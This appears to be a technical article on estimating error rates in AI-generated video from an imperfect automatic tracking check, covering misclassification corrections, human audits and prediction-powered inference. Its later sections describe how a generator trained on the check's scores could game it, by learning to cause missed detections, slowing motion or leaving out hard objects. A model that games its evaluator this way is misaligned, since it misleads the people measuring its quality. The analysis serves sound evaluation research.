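The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 tracks with a defect rate of 5%, and the check has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The check flags 40 of the 50 tracks with an error and 95 of the 950 without one. Of these 135 flags, about 30% are correct.

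The flag rate of 13.5% is nearly three times the defect rate, and it changes little when quality changes. A generator with no errors would still have a flag rate of 10%, and one with twice as many errors would have a flag rate of 17%.

Solving the formula for *D* gives

$$D = \frac{F + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, this is 0.035/0.7, or 5%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

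The correction can be large. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the estimated share with HIV falls to 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from tests of only 32 people without HIV.

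A small set of control footage causes the same problem for an identity check. If *J* stands for *Se* + *Sp* − 1, the variance of the estimated defect rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{F(1-F)}{n} + \frac{D^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m} + \frac{(1-D)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{r}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of generated tracks, *m* is the number of tracks with planted defects and *r* is the number of control tracks. With *n* = 1,000, *m* = 100 and *r* = 400, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the 5% could easily be 1% or 9%. The control tracks contribute 63% of the variance and the planted defects about 1%. When generator errors are rare, adding control footage therefore reduces the standard error far more than adding planted defects.

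### When the correction fails

The formula divides by *J*, so an error in the flag rate or the specificity has a larger effect on the estimated defect rate when *J* is small. If *J* is zero, the check flags tracks with and without an error equally often, and the flag rate contains no information about the defect rate.

Even a fairly good check can give an unstable estimate. The table shows how the estimate from the same 135 flags changes when the specificity used in the correction is slightly wrong.

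| Specificity used in the correction | Estimated defect rate |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | −0.8% |
| 0.87 | 0.7% |
| 0.90 (the true value) | 5.0% |
| 0.93 | 8.9% |

An error of three percentage points would change the estimate to under 1% in one direction or almost 9% in the other. Control footage that is slightly easier or harder to track than the generated clips could cause an error of that size.

Negative estimates are common with this method, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, replaces negative values with zero. This gives a possible value but can hide evidence that the specificity is wrong for these clips. If an estimate is clearly negative, the check flagged fewer tracks than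 its assumed false-alarm rate would produce on flawless video, so the specificity probably does not apply. A slightly negative estimate may be due to chance, since about half of all estimates for a generator with no errors would fall below zero.

A confidence interval should account for the uncertainty in all three inputs. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval that Rogan and Gladen originally proposed performs poorly. An alternative is to bootstrap, which means repeating the calculation on many random resamplings of the data and measuring how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers, because comparisons within one paper are related, and draws new values for sensitivity and specificity each time. For generated video, researchers should resample whole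 clips, since tracks from the same clip are also related.

The sensitivity must also refer to the same unit as the flag rate. Suppose the check finds each planted defect with probability 0.8. If a track contains two defects and the check finds them independently, it flags the track 96% of the time. Using 0.8 in a formula for tracks would then overestimate the defect rate.

If the check flags nothing, the correction cannot help. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions, in which a language model that was supposed to find defects flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23. With a flag rate of zero, the formula's numerator is *Sp* − 1, which is never positive, so the estimated defect rate cannot be above zero either.

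### How a ranking can reverse

The same check can have different false-alarm rates on different generators. SAM 2 can lose fast-moving objects (*HiM2SAM*, 2025), so a check that uses it may raise fewer false alarms on a generator whose objects move slowly than on one whose objects move fast.

In this invented example, the check has a sensitivity of 0.8 for both generators, and each produces 1,000 tracks.

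| Generator | Defect rate | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow motion | 8% | 0.97 | 64 | 28 | 9.2% |
| Fast motion | 4% | 0.90 | 32 | 96 | 12.8% |

The fast-motion generator makes half as many errors but gets more flags. With these defect rates, the ranking reverses when the check falsely flags more than 6.2% of that generator's clean tracks.

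Correcting each flag rate with the generator's own specificity gives the true defect rates, 8% for slow motion and 4% for fast motion. If researchers instead use the average specificity, 0.935, for both, the estimates are 3.6% for slow motion and 8.6% for fast motion. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 3.6 points between the flag rates to 5.0 between the estimates. Using the same error rates for both generators cannot correct a reversed ranking as long as *J* is positive, because the formula subtracts the same number from both flag rates and divides both results by *J*.

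Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this effect when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Another language model judged whether their answers to biology questions were correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead with two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
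|---|---|---|
| Raw judgements | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |

With shared error rates, even the 95% confidence intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate rates gave intervals that included the true difference but were too wide to be useful, running from −63.5 to +52.8 points with Mistral Large as the judge. They were this wide because *J* was low for Gemma's answers, only 0.09 with Mistral Large and 0.18 with the other judge.

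The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no check, but these judges graded text, so their figures do not predict how far a tracker will distort a comparison. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* separately for each model, along with the difference in *J* and confidence intervals. A clear difference in *J* is a reason not to share error rates between models, but a similar *J* is not enough to justify sharing them. For example, a sensitivity of 0.8 with a specificity of 0.9 gives a *J* of 0.7, as does a sensitivity of 0.9 with a specificity of 0.8. At a defect rate of 5%, the first pair produces a flag rate of 13.5% and the second produces 23.5%.

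Rankings based on small differences between generators are especially uncertain. In the DynSC-Eval tests on five-second clips, Zhang and colleagues found spike rates of 13.2% for Seedance 2.0, 13.8% for MiniMax H3 and 14.1% for Kling 3.0. The spike rate is the percentage of tracks flagged, which includes false alarms, so a difference of about one percentage point in false alarms could account for the whole ranking.

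The unit of counting also affects comparisons between clip lengths and between generators. When clips grew from five to fifteen seconds, the spike rate rose for all three generators. But the event rate, the number of flagged events per 100 seconds of tracked time, fell from 4.9 to 4.3 for Seedance 2.0 and from 5.0 to 3.7 for Kling 3.0. The higher spike rates therefore don't show that these two generators make errors more often in longer clips. Among generators of 60-second video, LongLive had the highest spike rate, 46.5%, but the lowest event rate.

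### Auditing flagged and unflagged tracks

An audit avoids the need to borrow error rates. People review a random sample of the flagged tracks and another of the unflagged tracks, and researchers weight the two results by the size of each group:

$$D = F\,p_1 + (1-F)\,p_0$$

Here *p*₁ is the share of reviewed flagged tracks in which people find a generator error, and *p*₀ is the corresponding share for reviewed unflagged tracks.

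In the example with 135 flags, suppose people find errors in 18 of 60 flagged tracks and 1 of 100 unflagged ones. The estimated defect rate is 0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.01, or 4.9%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{F^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{60} + (1-F)^2\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{100}}$$

which is about 1.2 percentage points. If people reviewed 160 tracks chosen at random from the whole set, the standard error would be 1.7 points. They would need to review about 340 random tracks to match the audit.

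The unflagged tracks contribute 54% of the variance, although people found only one error among them. They make up 865 of the 1,000 tracks, so each error found there adds almost 0.9 percentage points to the estimate. With no errors in the sample, the estimate would be 4.1%, and with two it would be 5.8%.

One error in 100 is also compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to about 5.4%. At the upper end, the unflagged group would contain about 47 errors, more than the estimated 40 in the flagged group. The check's sensitivity would then be about 46%, not the 82% estimated from the audit. An audit of this size can thus give a reasonable estimate of the defect rate while leaving the sensitivity very uncertain.

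Reviewers who checked only the flagged tracks would find none of the misses. The batch from *Catching One in Five* had no flagged conversations to review. Reviewers should also watch some complete clips, because a list of tracks leaves out objects the detector never found.

### Errors by human reviewers

The audit treats the reviewers' answers as correct, but people can overlook a defect that lasts a few frames. At 24 frames per second, a three-frame disappearance lasts an eighth of a second.

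The human studies of generated video described so far offer only indirect evidence on whether people notice such brief glitches. The two annotators of the *RoboProbe* videos usually agreed, but two people can agree because both missed the same defect. The raters of *IntPhys 2* usually recognised impossible events, but many of those events leave a lasting result, such as a ball that stays blue. Neither result shows what share of three-frame disappearances a reviewer would find.

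Missed errors and false reports by reviewers affect the audit differently. If reviewers find only 80% of the generator errors in each group and never report a false one, the true defect rate is about 6.1%, not the estimated 4.9%. If they wrongly report errors in 1% of clean tracks, they would on average report an error in about one of the 100 unflagged tracks even if the check had missed nothing.

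Reviewers may also miss the same defects as the check. Viewers can easily overlook a one-frame change, and DynSC-Eval's averaging in pairs can hide it too. Reviewers would then count a defective track in the unflagged group as clean, and the audit would overstate the check's sensitivity.

Researchers can measure reviewers' mistakes by adding clips with planted defects to the audit. Using defects that last 1, 3 and 12 frames would show how detection depends on duration, and including clean clips would show how often reviewers report defects that are not there. Letting reviewers step through the frames should help them find defects.

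### Combining human labels with all the flags

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide another way to combine a few human labels with many automatic results. It starts with the automatic estimate and subtracts the average error measured on the labelled sample. For a flag rate, the formula is

$$D = F - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{flag}_j - \text{label}_j)$$

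Suppose people label a random sample of 160 of the 1,000 tracks and find 8 errors, while the check flags 22 of the same tracks. The check overcounts by 14 errors, or 8.75% of the sample. If it flags 13.5% of the remaining tracks, the estimated defect rate is 13.5% − 8.75%, or 4.75%.

The method needs no assumptions about how the check works or how accurate it is, but the labels must come from a random sample of the tracks that the estimate describes. Labels from one generator's videos therefore generally can't be used to correct the flags on another's.

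If the check is inaccurate, the result can be less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a weight *λ*:

$$D = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(F - F_m)$$

Here *ȳ* and *F*ₘ are the defect rate and the flag rate in the labelled sample. The formula uses only the human labels when *λ* = 0 and is the original method when *λ* = 1. *PPI++* sets the weight *λ* from the data, so a poor check has less influence.

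*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variances of these methods. The table applies its formulas to 160 labelled and 840 unlabelled tracks, with a true defect rate of 5%, sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9. The last row is the audit described earlier.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the 160 labels | 3.8 points |
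| Prediction-powered inference | 2.7 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.7 points |
| PPI++, with the best weight of about 0.24 | 1.6 points |
| Audit of 60 flagged and 100 unflagged tracks | 1.2 points |

The original prediction-powered method does worse than the human labels alone because most of the flags are false alarms. If the check had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, the method's standard error would fall to 1.2 points, while that of the human labels alone would stay at 1.7. Chen and colleagues prove that for large samples the original method is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen with error rates estimated from the same labels. Rogan–Gladen is still useful when nobody has labelled the generator's tracks, provided error rates from other footage apply to them.

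For this check, choosing which tracks people review helps more than choosing a better formula for a random sample. Most of the errors are in flagged tracks. A random sample of 160 tracks would contain only about 22 flagged ones, whereas the audit includes 60.

Human labels can also correct the direction of a comparison and still leave its size wrong. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other. Gemma was ahead, but both estimates were about three times its true lead.

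### Training a generator on the check's scores

Training raises the stakes because the generator changes in response to the check. Zhang and colleagues used DynSC-Eval's scores as a reward, a number that training tries to increase. They began with video generators that they had already trained on real driving footage. The reward is

$$R = -(0.30\,C_{spike} + 0.30\,C_{adj} + 0.30\,C_{worst} + 0.10\,C_{ref})$$

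The four costs are scaled versions of the spike rate, the mean adjacent drift, the worst-frame drift and the mean reference drift. A video gets a higher reward when its tracks have fewer flags and its objects change less in appearance.

For each text prompt, the generator makes eight videos. DynSC-Eval scores them, and the training program compares each score with the average for that prompt. It then adjusts a small set of added weights to make the generator more likely to produce videos like the higher-scoring ones. A frozen copy of the original generator limits how far the trained one can diverge from it. Zhang and colleagues used 300 prompts describing traffic with several vehicles.

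After 75 training steps, the generators were tested on a separate set of 100 videos. For Wan-2.1-1.3B, the spike rate fell from 25.6% to 22.2%, and the six DynSC-Eval scores improved, falling by an average of 13.8%. SANA-2B's scores fell by an average of 5.7%. All six scores also improved for ReSim, which starts from an image, and for versions of Wan that generate 10-second and 30-second videos.

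Zhang and colleagues then tested parts of the reward separately on Wan. The local-only reward uses the spike rate and the mean adjacent drift, and the global-only reward uses the other two costs. The last column shows VBench's dynamic degree, which measures how much movement the videos contain.

| Reward | Spike rate | Mean adjacent drift | Worst-frame drift | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
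| No reward training | 25.6% | 0.106 | 0.44 | 92 |
| Local only | 24.4% | 0.087 | 0.39 | 85 |
| Global only | 26.9% | 0.097 | 0.42 | 91 |
| Local and global | 22.2% | 0.088 | 0.40 | 92 |

The local-only reward cut measured motion from 92 to 85, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it tends to make the generator slow everything down. It also gave the best results on four of DynSC-Eval's six scores, including both of the table's drift scores. Choosing a generator by those four scores alone would therefore select the one that lost the most movement.

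Dynamic degree classifies each video as moving or nearly still, so the drop means that seven fewer of the 100 videos counted as moving. If the two sets of videos were independent, the drop's standard error would be about 4.5 points, so chance could explain some or all of it. But this reward would naturally favor slower motion, since an object that moves less usually changes less between frames.

The combined reward kept the dynamic degree at 92. This rules out a large increase in nearly still videos, but a car could slow down a lot and its video would still count as moving. For SANA, the dynamic degree fell from 91 to 89.

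### What the lower scores could mean

The experiment shows that training on DynSC-Eval can improve its scores on new videos. It does not establish how many fewer generator errors a viewer would find, because the final evaluation uses the same detector, tracker and embedding model as the reward, and Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings. They do show examples in which training helped, including a parked car that holds its shape better and a distant car that no longer drifts.

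If the check had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for Wan's driving videos, the fall in the spike rate from 25.6% to 22.2% would mean that the defect rate fell from 22.3% to 17.4%. But the spike rate could fall by the same amount with no change in the defect rate if false alarms fell from 10% to 5.6% of clean tracks. These error rates are invented because DynSC-Eval's specificity on such videos is unknown.

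The training method could favour videos with fewer defects or videos whose defects the check misses. Suppose a car vanishes in all eight videos for a prompt. The check flags seven of them, but in the eighth the track moves to a similar car nearby and the check misses the error. If the flagged videos have a reward of −1 and the eighth has 0, the eighth is 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average and the others are 0.4 below it. Training therefore reinforces the eighth video most strongly, although it has the same defect as the others.

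One accidental miss would have little lasting effect, but if some visible feature regularly causes misses, the generator could learn to produce it. For example, it might place similar cars closer together, or make an object fade out instead of vanishing between frames. False alarms could also influence training. If the tracker often loses fast, blurred cars that the generator has drawn correctly, the reward will favour slower, sharper ones.

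A generator could also improve its score by leaving out difficult objects. Suppose a street scene has six large cars and four small ones, and the check flags 5% of the large cars and 50% of the small ones. The expected spike rate is 23%. If the generator leaves out the small cars, the rate falls to 5%, although the large cars are no better. Zhang and colleagues anticipated the extreme case and gave a reward of −10 to any video without a usable track, but that penalty does not apply to a video that still has six cars. The VBench scores they report after training cover motion and picture quality, not the number of objects.

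Of these effects, the experiment provides evidence only for the slowdown under the local-only reward. Learning to cause misses, avoiding blur and leaving out small objects are possibilities that follow from how the reward works. Researchers could test for them by comparing the number, size and speed of objects in videos generated before and after training, and by auditing the tracks from both sets.

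### Training with SAM 2's internal features

A tracker can influence a generator without supplying a reward. In *Structure From Tracking*, Fei, Stoica and colleagues (2025) used SAM 2 to teach the video generator CogVideoX how the parts of people and animals move together. They call the resulting generator SAM2VideoX.

They ran SAM 2 on 9,837 real clips, each showing a single person or animal, once forwards and once backwards. For each small region of a frame, they compared SAM 2's features with those of a 7-by-7 neighbourhood in the next frame. The resulting pattern of similarities shows where that region probably moved. They then trained CogVideoX to generate the same clips and, at the same time, to produce a similar pattern in its internal features.

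The results improved on measures that do not use SAM 2. The Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how far a set of generated videos differs statistically from real ones, fell from 660 for the original CogVideoX to 465 after ordinary training on the clips, and to 361 with SAM 2's features. In a blind study with 40 prompts, people compared pairs of videos, and 71.4% of the ratings favoured SAM2VideoX. They chose the video with smoother motion and a more consistent subject, so the study measures preference and not how many identity violations remained.

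Fei and colleagues also trained a version to predict the outlines that SAM 2 produced. They left its consistency scores out of their main comparison because its dynamic degree was lower than the original's, 44.59 against 45.95. A still video can score almost perfectly for consistency. The difference is small, about one video if they made one for each of the 85 test images, though they describe it as a collapse towards static video. Excluding generators whose videos contain less motion is still a useful precaution when comparing flag rates.

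A check that uses SAM 2 would be less independent when applied to SAM2VideoX than to a generator trained without SAM 2. The training encourages CogVideoX to connect regions from frame to frame much as SAM 2 does, so its videos could become easier for SAM 2 to follow, even where an object has changed incorrectly. Suppose the defect rate stays at 5%, but specificity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The flag rate then drops from 13.5% to about 8.3% without any reduction in generator errors.

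*Structure From Tracking* does not show that this happens. Fei and colleagues did not evaluate their generator with SAM 2, and better motion would make objects easier for any tracker to follow. Their method also differs from a reward based on flags because SAM 2 processed real clips, so the training never favoured a generated video because SAM 2 had missed an error in it. A generator is under more direct pressure to exploit a tracker's mistakes when the tracker's results on generated video determine the reward, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

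Using a different tracker for the final evaluation would reduce the dependence, although both trackers can still fail on the same fast or blurred objects. Researchers should also repeat the human audit on the trained generator's videos, because error rates measured before training may no longer apply. Detecting a small improvement takes many labels. If the defect rate falls from 5% to 4%, auditing 160 tracks from each version of the generator would measure that one-point difference with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would require people to review roughly 1,800 tracks from each version.
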